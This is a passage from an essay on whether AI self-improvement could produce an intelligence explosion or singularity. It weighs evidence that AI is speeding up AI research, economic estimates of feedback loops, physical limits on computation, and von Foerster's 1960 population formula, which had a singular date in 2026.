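Falling research productivity doesn't settle whether the self-improvement loop would fade. That depends on whether each gain makes possible more extra research than the next gain requires. In semiconductors, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that period, so keeping up the pace took eighteen times the research effort, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings in the number of transistors. If the chips could have done the research themselves, research effort would have grown faster than the difficulty, and progress would have sped up.

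Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks would limit the acceleration. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Mining, power generation and the construction of chip factories may belong to the slow tenth. This is a good argument against an explosion that takes days, but a weaker one against Chalmers, who allows decades, because a tenfold acceleration would fit several decades of research into a few years.

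Thorstad adds that every path to better machines eventually runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much power through a chip before it overheats. How much this matters depends on where the limits are. A limit a million times above the human level would eventually stop growth but still allow superintelligence.

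His last objection is that intelligence lags behind the resources that engineers put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, and found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in each. If the same holds for intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in computing power.

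Part of this comes from the choice of scale, since chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad challenged defenders to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and METR's later time horizon is one. But it measures the length of tasks a system can handle, and a system that can handle tasks twice as long is not obviously twice as good at designing AI. The self-improvement loop depends on how such measures relate to skill at designing AI, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts show.

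In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) also examined a model by Bostrom that predicts faster growth. In it, the rate of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom supposed that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under a roughly constant design effort, which implies that recalcitrance had been falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. Once the machine supplies the effort itself, the rate of improvement rises with the square of its intelligence, so growth is hyperbolic and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad answered that design effort was far from constant, as the eighteen-fold increase in chip research shows. This refutes Bostrom's derivation of the infinity but not Chalmers's argument, which requires only constant percentage gains.

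### Superintelligence, not infinity

If Chalmers's premises are true and no defeater intervenes, there will be machines far more intelligent than any human. The argument doesn't imply that their intelligence will be infinite. If each year brings a new generation 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows exponentially but remains finite on every date. An endless series of generations reaches infinite intelligence by a finite date only if the time between generations shrinks quickly enough, as Ord's theorem requires.

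Chalmers has a separate argument for speed. AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain, so the later steps should take less time than the first. That makes "within decades" more plausible, but speeding up the series doesn't make it infinite. He expected the laws of physics to stop the process at some point and thought "singularity" in the strict mathematical sense might not apply.

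Hanson complained that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting. IQ scores have been rising by three points per decade, and culture also makes people more capable, so superintelligence would eventually arrive without machines. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three points per decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, a remarkable gain but far smaller than the gap between people and mice.

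### How much AI now speeds up AI research

Chalmers had no measurements of the loop. Since 2025, AI companies and outside researchers have begun to collect some, and the most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For about eleven weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. It used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

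METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its overall estimate was more cautious than the benchmark figure: about a doubling, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the doubling applies to "well specified tasks" and that members of METR's team disagreed with one another.

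Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with only a doubling of progress. They may have overestimated. In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were working faster, although newer data in METR's February 2026 progress report point to a speed-up. The two figures may also differ because writing code is only part of research. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) used a standard economic model to calculate that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold rise in code would multiply their total output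 by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR also saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This would count against Thorstad if readers could see the analysis, which is among the redacted parts.

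The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposed a different cause for the acceleration. In 2024, when AI was too weak to help much with research, OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast. That speed-up came with reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 and a very similar one in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI confirms the earlier change, dating a 90 percent acceleration across the industry to April 2024, and found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. METR had access to internal evidence that might rule out this explanation, but the published evidence does not.

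A more recent change at OpenAI is harder to explain this way. OpenAI published the results of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code, scored by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Base models have not yet gone through reasoning training, so a late start with that technique cannot be the direct cause. The cause could still be more computing, better data or ideas from human researchers, and the data on the faster decline cover less than a year.

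Even if AI caused all of these accelerations, a single doubling of the pace is not an explosion, because a self-sustaining loop would make the pace keep rising. By nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's pace of progress was roughly steady both before and after the change. But METR found that AI's contribution was growing, and employees' estimates of their own productivity had doubled within months, so the pace may still be rising.

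### What AI systems can do unaided

The loop also depends on how much of the research AI can do without people. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the company's progress toward its goal of an automated AI researcher. According to Naam, its agents completed unaided 86 percent of the tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that for tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention.

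These results are far from full automation, because research consists of long chains of tasks. If a project needed ten of the short tasks in a row, and agents had an independent 86 percent chance of completing each one, they would finish the project unaided about 22 percent of the time. Real agents can notice some failures and try again, so the true figure may be higher. The data have other limits. The Rundown AI points out that the September charts left out uncertain outcomes and that OpenAI made no controlled comparison. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may change as they learn what agents do well.

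These figures are well below what benchmarks would suggest. Naam estimated that OpenAI's models could complete research tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 percent reliability in July, whereas METR had estimated three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own software tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the twelvefold gap is only a rough guide. Naam takes the gap as a reason not to judge the strength of the loop by benchmarks.

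People were also still essential at Anthropic. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprints, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to The Indian Express, METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### Whether each gain would pay for the next

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the loop's strength under full automation. It measures how many times the output of AI research doubles when the input doubles. Researchers often call this number r, although it is not the exponent r in the growth equation. Both have a threshold of 1, above which each gain is more than enough to produce the next and progress accelerates, and below which progress slows down.

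For AI software, they cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose that input means all the research done so far, and that the AI workforce doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency requires about 1.8 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many workers are available, so each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last. At 3.6 it would take 61 percent as long, and at 0.4 it would take 2.8 times as long. The range therefore includes both an explosion and a feedback loop that quickly slows down. Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 50 percent that software alone could sustain acceleration.

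They then add two slower loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more chips.

| Type of explosion | Loops involved | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better software | About three months, to train a new model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Better software and chip designs | Many months, to put new designs into production | About 75% |
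| Full-stack | Better software and chips, and more chips | Years, to build factories | About 90% |

The more likely an explosion is to accelerate, the longer its slowest feedback loop takes. The odds of acceleration are high for chip production because doubling the number of robots that can build more robots doubles their output, and any improvement in their design adds to that. But a full-stack explosion can't happen within weeks if it depends on factories that take years to build. The percentages are the authors' judgements, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, which Chalmers would call defeaters.

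Naam is much more pessimistic. Using the best current data, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission, this would mean that one improvement now triggers between 0.1 and 0.2 further improvements, so the process would die out after adding at most a quarter to the original gain. If Naam's measure is comparable with Forethought's, his estimate is well below the bottom of Forethought's range. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop. He expects AI to become increasingly autonomous, but he doesn't expect returns ever to rise enough for a runaway loop. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

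The two sides may disagree partly because they consider different outputs. Forethought's estimate concerns how efficiently software uses computing, whereas Naam looks at capabilities and research tasks. Davidson and colleagues themselves note that one jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, but if progress depends more on better researchers than on more of them, a value of 1.2 for efficiency could go with a much weaker loop for capability. Neither side can measure this directly while people still do part of the work.

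### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. It is hard to say that a model at Anthropic improves itself, because although the model writes most of the code, employees decide what to work on and the result is a different model. Naam cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

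Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on what counts as the "self". The Indian Express uses a narrow definition, under which an AI system must develop its successor without any human intervention, and this has not happened yet. If the self is instead the whole company, with its staff, computers and models, recursive self-improvement began long ago. But in this wider sense it is ordinary. Chipmakers have been improving themselves for decades by designing new chips on computers that contain the old ones, and no intelligence explosion followed.

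Chalmers's induction has the same ambiguity. It assumes that each machine creates the next, so every gain makes the creator more capable. When the creator is a company, its models improve with each generation, but the people who choose projects and judge results stay much the same. Proportionality could then fail for the company even if it held for the models. As people do less of the work, the company behaves more like the machine in Good's argument.

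Salvaggio doubts that people can leave so easily, because a system needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement. He quotes a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". In mathematics and much of coding, a computer can check the answer, and companies train their models on such problems. It is much harder to check automatically whether a research question is worth asking. Salvaggio also worries that many agents with the same training will converge on the same ideas.

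To support this, he describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers by human scientists, who then graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. The experiment tested only the models of that summer, so the weakness may be temporary. For now, people make these judgements. OpenAI said in September that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

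## What physics would have to allow

Even if machines did all the research and each gain was more than enough to produce the next, they would still be made of matter and run on energy. For their computing speed to become infinite by a finite date, there would have to be no minimum time for a step of computation. A bounded region would have to hold unlimited energy and memory and shed unlimited heat. Signals would have to cross the machine without ever delaying the loop, and no experiment or factory could have a minimum duration. Known physics limits each of these except the last, where the evidence for a limit comes from engineering and biology.

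### Energy and speed

A computer works by changing from one state to another. Two quantum states are fully distinct, or orthogonal, if some measurement could always tell them apart. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that to change into an orthogonal state, a system needs a time of at least

h/(4E)

where E is its average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^−34 joule-seconds.

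The reason is that a quantum state combines components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. A state with a single energy never changes measurably. Other states change as their components drift out of step, which happens sooner at higher energies. The overlap between a state and its later self starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two are orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin applied the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) to every component and found that the overlap cannot reach 0 before h/(4E), where E is the average energy. Earlier physicists had a similar formula that used the spread of the energies instead of their average. A system can have a low average energy and a very large spread, so that formula left open whether a system with little energy could change arbitrarily fast.

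Only a system that flips back and forth between two states can keep up this pace. A system that moves through a long sequence of distinct states can go at most half as fast, at 2E/h states per second, so each extra joule adds at most 3 × 10^33 states per second. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total rate, because each processor slows down in proportion.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd used the two-state rate, and the rate for long sequences would halve this figure. To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn all its mass into usable energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at about 600 million degrees. For ordinary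 matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimated about 10^40 operations per second.

The theorem limits how fast states can change, and treating each change as one operation is a further assumption. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described quantum systems whose clock speed, relative to their energy, grows without limit as the computation gets longer. He concluded that a cap on computing speed requires limits on information density and signal speed as well as on energy. A review article, *Quantum speed limits* (2017), makes the same point. Lloyd's figure is therefore a ceiling only in combination with those limits.

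### Memory and gravity

The limit on information comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A system that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. A memory of m bits needs 2^m distinguishable states, and a finite amount of energy in a finite space has only finitely many. For a kilogram within five centimetres of its centre, the formula gives about 10^42 bits. Lloyd expected far less in practice. He calculated that if all the energy became radiation, the computer would have room for about 2 × 10^31 bits, compared with about 10^10 in a laptop of the time.

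Packing more energy into the same space raises both limits, but gravity restricts how much will fit. A mass m collapses into a black hole once it fits within a radius of 2Gm/c², where G is the gravitational constant. A sphere 10 centimetres across can therefore hold no more than about 3.4 × 10^25 kilograms, nearly six times the mass of the Earth. At Lloyd's rate, that much mass would allow about 2 × 10^76 operations per second, which is only 85 doublings above the figure for one kilogram.

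Lloyd also considered squeezing the kilogram until it became a black hole, about 10^−27 metres in radius. Its maximum computing speed would stay the same, and its memory would shrink to 4 × 10^16 bits. It would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need three billion years to perform that many. Nobody knows whether a black hole could work as a computer, because that depends on a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists do not yet have.

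### Heat

Erasing a bit releases heat of at least

k_B T ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree. The physicist Rolf Landauer found this minimum. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The laws of motion never take two different starting states to the same final state, yet erasure leaves a bit at 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The difference has to survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

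Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation in steps that could also run backwards, and so avoid erasure. But every real machine makes errors and has to erase information to correct them. Lloyd calculated that his computer would overheat at full speed if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even below that rate, it would need an energy flow of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. He took this as a reason to run such a machine well below its maximum speed.

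For machines that do erase bits, the power supply firmly limits how many they can erase per second. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts at room temperature can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^28 bits per second. To derive a ceiling on improvement from such a limit, Anbar Jafari and colleagues must also assume that each erased bit adds only a limited amount of capability. This is plausible for speed or memory but harder to establish for intelligence, which has no agreed unit.

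### How far the doublings could go

These limits show where the series of ever shorter doublings would have to stop. Suppose a one-kilogram machine, 10 centimetres across, starts at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Its first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and so on. Lloyd's ceiling is 5.4 × 10^35 times higher than the starting speed, or about 119 doublings away. (Each of the H100's operations is a calculation with long numbers and involves many of Lloyd's elementary ones, so the true distance may be ten doublings or so shorter.)

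| Doubling | Time available | Speed afterwards (operations per second) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 3 × 10^16 | Training a new AI model takes about three months |
| 11th | 17 hours | 2 × 10^18 | Fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day |
| 59th | 0.22 nanoseconds | 6 × 10^32 | Light needs 0.33 nanoseconds to cross the machine |
| 84th | 7 × 10^−18 seconds | 2 × 10^40 | Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is 10^40 |
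| 119th | 2 × 10^−28 seconds | 7 × 10^50 | Lloyd's ceiling is 5.4 × 10^50 |

The speed of light becomes a problem long before the supply of energy does. Every doubling in the series takes the same amount of computation, about 6 × 10^22 operations, and by the 59th doubling the machine could do that many in 0.22 nanoseconds. A signal could not cross the machine in that time, so an improvement made on one side could not help the other until the doubling was over. The machine would then still be some 60 doublings below Lloyd's ceiling.

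Signals in a smaller machine would have shorter distances to cover, but the machine's width would have to halve with every further doubling. In the time available for the 119th doubling, light travels about a thirty-thousandth of the width of a proton. Heat becomes a problem at about the same stage as the speed of light. If the one-kilogram machine erased one bit per operation at room temperature, after 60 doublings it would give off more than three trillion watts, about as much as all the world's power stations produce.

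Machines could also grow outwards instead of getting faster. A signal can reach a volume of about (ct)³ in time t, as *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* notes, so the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time. This growth follows the power-law equation with r = 2/3 and is slower than exponential. After spreading at nearly the speed of light for 100 years, a civilization would need another 26 years to double its volume, and after 1,000 years it would need another 260. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that the galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so if a mind the size of a galaxy would be more intelligent than one the size of a solar system, it would be a very long time before anyone could build it.

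### The time that experiments and factories take

No law of physics fixes a minimum time for building a factory or testing a design. Ord finds that the processes for improving AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to develop. Better ways to train a model take months to work out and apply. Rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model, such as its instructions and tools, can take seconds. The fastest processes improve only a small part of the system, such as a model's tools but not the model itself, so Ord expects them to run out of gains soon if nothing else changes.

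Davidson and colleagues looked to biology for the fastest possible pace of production. A female fruit fly can lay up to 100 eggs a day, and an egg becomes an adult in about a week, so under ideal conditions a population can double roughly once a day. Each new fly has a new brain, so it is physically possible to copy a kind of computer this quickly. Chips might take longer because they have to run any program people write for them, which a fly's brain cannot do. But evolution probably did not find the fastest design. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years.

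Robots are much slower to copy with present technology. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that robots that build more robots could double in number in about a year, given abundant AI to do the thinking. If better technology made robots twice as easy to build, their growth rate would double.

Even if every doubling took at least one day, progress could be very fast. If the doubling times shrink on schedule until they reach that minimum, the first ten doublings would take almost four years. The remaining 109 doublings up to Lloyd's ceiling would take less than four months, if no other limit intervened.

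### Machines that speed up forever

An accelerating machine, or Zeno machine, would take half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over the next, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. The mathematician Hermann Weyl argued in 1949 that anyone who thinks a runner can cover half a track, then half of what remains, and so on, should also accept that such a machine is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016), the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum addressed an important difference between the two, which is that the runner moves continuously while the machine performs separate actions. The runner also never has to speed up, because each stretch is half as long as the last, whereas the machine has to do each full step in half the time of the one before.

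Classical mechanics allows some processes of this kind. Jon Pérez Laraudogoita described a row of infinitely many particles of equal mass, with each gap half as wide as the one before. A moving particle hits the first and stops, the first hits the second and stops, and so on, with infinitely many collisions completed after one second. Nothing moves faster than the original particle, and the whole row fits into a short space. But the particles must get smaller without limit while their mass stays the same, so their density grows without limit, which is impossible for matter made of atoms.

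Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a machine can run on a given amount of energy. If every step leads to an orthogonal state, then by Margolus and Levitin's formula each halving of the step time doubles the energy required, and the 169th step of the one-second machine needs more energy than a kilogram of matter contains. The machine must also be small enough for light to cross it during the step. For steps shorter than about 10^−43 seconds, the energy required would form a black hole in a space that small. This is a rough estimate, since it applies present theories at a scale where physicists expect them to fail. If it is right, steps have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into a finite time, and Ord's theorem rules out a singular date. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, reaches a similar but more general conclusion. If a process gives off energy at a constant rate and someone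 speeds it up infinitely, its energy density becomes infinite, and the resulting gravity would presumably alter the process.

### Borrowing time from general relativity

In general relativity, the time that passes between two events depends on the route taken through space and time. This suggests a way to finish an infinite computation without speeding up the computer. Suppose Bob takes a computer along a route on which infinite time passes. He tests the even numbers above 2 one by one, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and sends Alice a signal if he finds it. Alice takes a different route, on which a finite time passes, and reaches a place where a signal from any point on Bob's journey could have arrived. If she has received nothing by then, no such number exists.

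A universe that contains two such routes is called a Malament-Hogarth spacetime. In such a spacetime, Bob's machines could improve by 10 percent a year forever, and by Alice's clock they would pass every finite level before a finite date. Ord's theorem still holds, because the generation times shrink towards zero by her clock.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several obstacles to such a computation. In the standard example, anti-de Sitter spacetime, Bob needs an infinite amount of fuel to follow his route. His signals also reach Alice at ever higher frequencies, until the slightest thermal noise drowns out the message. Other examples avoid both problems but allow travel into the past, or contain holes in space and time that may not be physically reasonable. All of these examples contain naked singularities, where prediction breaks down in a way that outside observers can see.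 The physicist Roger Penrose conjectured that no physically reasonable universe has such singularities. Nobody has settled whether he is right, so the computation may still be possible.

According to Wolfram, Alice could in principle fall into a rotating black hole and see the whole infinite future of the outside universe go by before she crossed a second, inner horizon. This works only if the black hole is perfectly symmetrical, and the effect is presumably unstable. In a black hole that does not rotate, she would hit the centre before she could see that whole future. Even with a suitable black hole, Bob's computer would need unlimited energy and memory.

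### The Omega Point

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler proposed a way to get infinite computation from the end of the universe. He assumed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse into a final singularity, which he called the Omega Point. Intelligent life would steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences would supply energy, and the supply would grow without limit as the universe got smaller. Life could then complete infinitely many computing steps before the end, even though the collapse would take a finite time by an ordinary clock.

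Tipler's proposal is a Zeno machine the size of the universe. It gets the unlimited energy density it needs from a collapse in which, according to general relativity, density becomes infinite. But its last steps would be far shorter than the scale at which physicists need a quantum theory of gravity.

The main evidence against it is that the universe does not appear to be heading for a collapse. In 1998 astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up. If that continues, there will be no final collapse, and distant regions will lose contact with one another forever. Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, argue that the acceleration limits how much information any civilization can store and process, because only a finite volume stays within reach. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) estimates that a civilization could collect at most 1/64 of the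 energy now within the cosmic horizon. At the pace of Moore's law, computing power could keep doubling for at most 600 years, or about 300 to 400 doublings. Physicists do not know what causes the acceleration, so they cannot rule out a collapse, but it would be billions of years away and irrelevant to forecasts for this century.

The amount of computation the universe could have done so far is finite too. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. He put the total for all human-made computers up to about 2001 at no more than about 10^31 operations.

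### How much room is left

The ceiling on computing is finite but may be extremely high. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that effective compute could grow by a factor of about 10^23 using energy available on Earth, and about 10^32 using the entire output of the Sun.

Software accounts for a factor of about 10^12. Forethought assumed that training a future model, GPT-6, would take 10^29 operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. If the model's operations were as useful as the brain's, matching human learning would make training 100,000 times as efficient. The remaining factor of ten million comes from better data and better learning methods than the brain has. This is the least certain part of the estimate, because no law of physics fixes the efficiency of learning.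 Models that reach the same level with less training would also have less room for improvement.

For chips, Forethought supposed that a basic calculation erases about ten bits. Landauer's minimum then allows 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, about three million times as many as in 2025, and computers that avoid erasure could do better. Present chip technology will not get that far. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the energy that chips lose in switching transistors and in charging the wires between them. It estimates a 50 percent chance that improvement will stop before chips are 200 times as efficient as the H100. The efficiency of computers has risen about a quadrillionfold since 1946.

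The rest of the room comes from using more energy. AI chips could take 100 times their present share of electricity, and solar power on Earth could raise the total supply about 3,000-fold. Collecting all the Sun's light in space would raise it another billion-fold.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study that found that today's chips use 50 quintillion times the theoretical minimum energy per token, the small unit of text that a language model produces. This much larger figure can be misleading because the minimum covers only the 12 bits that the researchers assign to the token itself. A model performs billions of calculations to choose each token, so most of the gap reflects that work rather than waste in the hardware.

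If each jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is a thousandfold increase, a factor of 10^23 equals seven or eight such jumps and a factor of 10^32 equals ten or eleven. An increase of 10^23 would take 23 years at the recent pace of about tenfold a year, or 11 weeks with a doubling every day.

Progress might also stop far below these ceilings. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. Ord lists similar early limits for AI. Neural networks may fall well short of the best possible algorithms, and some skills may depend on data that nobody has recorded. The level at which an explosion ends could therefore depend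 on the kind of AI that started it.

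## Whether "after" means anything when the model gives no value

Physics gives good reasons to doubt that any quantity will become infinite by a finite date. A separate objection is that even if one did, nobody could meaningfully talk about what came next. *Will technology help us transcend the human condition*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, comes close to this view. It describes a singularity as so radical that we cannot assume any continuity between the worlds before and after it, and calls the later future "a perfect blank". That is mainly about what people can know. The bolder claim is that "after the singularity" refers to nothing, like "north of the North Pole".

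### The argument

The bolder claim rests on an argument that runs as follows.

1. If self-improvement is unbounded, capability passes every finite level before some date t*.
2. A model of this growth therefore gives no value for capability at t* or on any later date.
3. Talk about the world on a given date makes sense only if the model gives a value for that date.
4. So talk about the world after t* makes no sense.

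The argument applies only to the infinite-growth sense, because the other senses do not require any quantity to become infinite.

The conclusion could mean that no date later than t* exists. It could also mean only that the model gives no value for later dates, or that events before t* do not determine the state of the world afterwards. Step 3 conflates these three claims, although each needs different evidence.

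### Whether there is any later date

In general relativity, time can end. Inside the event horizon of a black hole that does not rotate, every possible path leads to the centre. The centre lies in a traveller's future, as tomorrow lies in ours, so no rocket can avoid it. In the black hole at the middle of our galaxy, which has about 4.3 million times the Sun's mass, a traveller would reach the centre within about 67 seconds of crossing the horizon.

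In general relativity, a clock measures the length of its own path through space and time. The traveller's path ends at the singularity and cannot be extended, so "after" has no meaning for the traveller. If the traveller starts a stopwatch at the horizon, there is no event at which it reads 68 seconds. Clocks outside the black hole keep running. If the whole universe collapsed, every path would end, and there would be no later date for anyone. But general relativity probably fails at the centre, so even the traveller's end of time is uncertain.

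In a growth model such as dA/dt = kA^r, by contrast, the modeller takes the whole line of dates for granted and then works out A on each one. In the worked example, A has no value in year 10, but year 10 is still on the axis, just as zero is still a number although 1/x has no value there. The dates don't depend on how fast a computer runs, because people count years by the Earth's motion around the Sun and seconds by the vibrations of caesium atoms.

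A defender of the argument could reply that an infinitely fast machine would need unlimited energy in a small space, which would damage space and time themselves. That may be right, but the damage would be local. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer collapsed into a black hole, it would evaporate almost at once and release as much energy as about 21 megatons of TNT. The explosion would devastate a large city, but time would still pass there afterward.

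Tipler's Omega Point is an exception. In his proposal, the infinite computation finishes only as the universe collapses, so there is no later date. But time ends because of the collapse rather than because the computation finishes.

A clock can also run out of time without any black hole. O'Connell (2018), in *Supertasks and Spacetime*, retells an example by the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, in which a satellite keeps accelerating towards the speed of light. After τ seconds on Earth its speed is

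v = c√(1 − e^(−2τ))

Moving clocks run slow, and at this speed the satellite's clock advances by only e^(−τ) seconds for each second on Earth. After ten seconds on Earth it reads 0.99995 seconds. It never reaches one second, because it would take infinitely many slices of time to add up to one. The satellite would need unlimited acceleration, and O'Connell expects it to disintegrate. For someone on board, "after one second" would refer to nothing, while the calendar on Earth would go on forever. A technological singularity would happen on a date in Earth's calendar, so there would be dates after it.

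### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

It is often true that a model gives no value for later dates, and the best-known example has now passed its singular date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published this formula for the number of people in the world:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, with decimals for the months, so the bracket is the number of years left until the singular date. The formula assumes that a larger human population grows faster per person, because people can communicate and join forces against their surroundings. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so each fly has fewer surviving offspring as the bottle fills up. The three researchers let the growth rate per person rise as a power of N. The power that best fitted the historical estimates was close to 1, so the formula is very nearly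 the power-law equation with r = 2.

The fit gave the singular date as 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The decimal corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November 2026 is both a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports a suggestion that the day was chosen as a joke, which is plausible because the margin of error is too wide to identify a particular day.

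By the formula, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. For the start of 1960, the bracket is 66.87. Raising it to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by that gives 2.8 billion people. The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions.

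| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Start of 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Start of 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Start of 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Start of 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| Start of 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| One day before the singular date | 62,000 | 8.3 |

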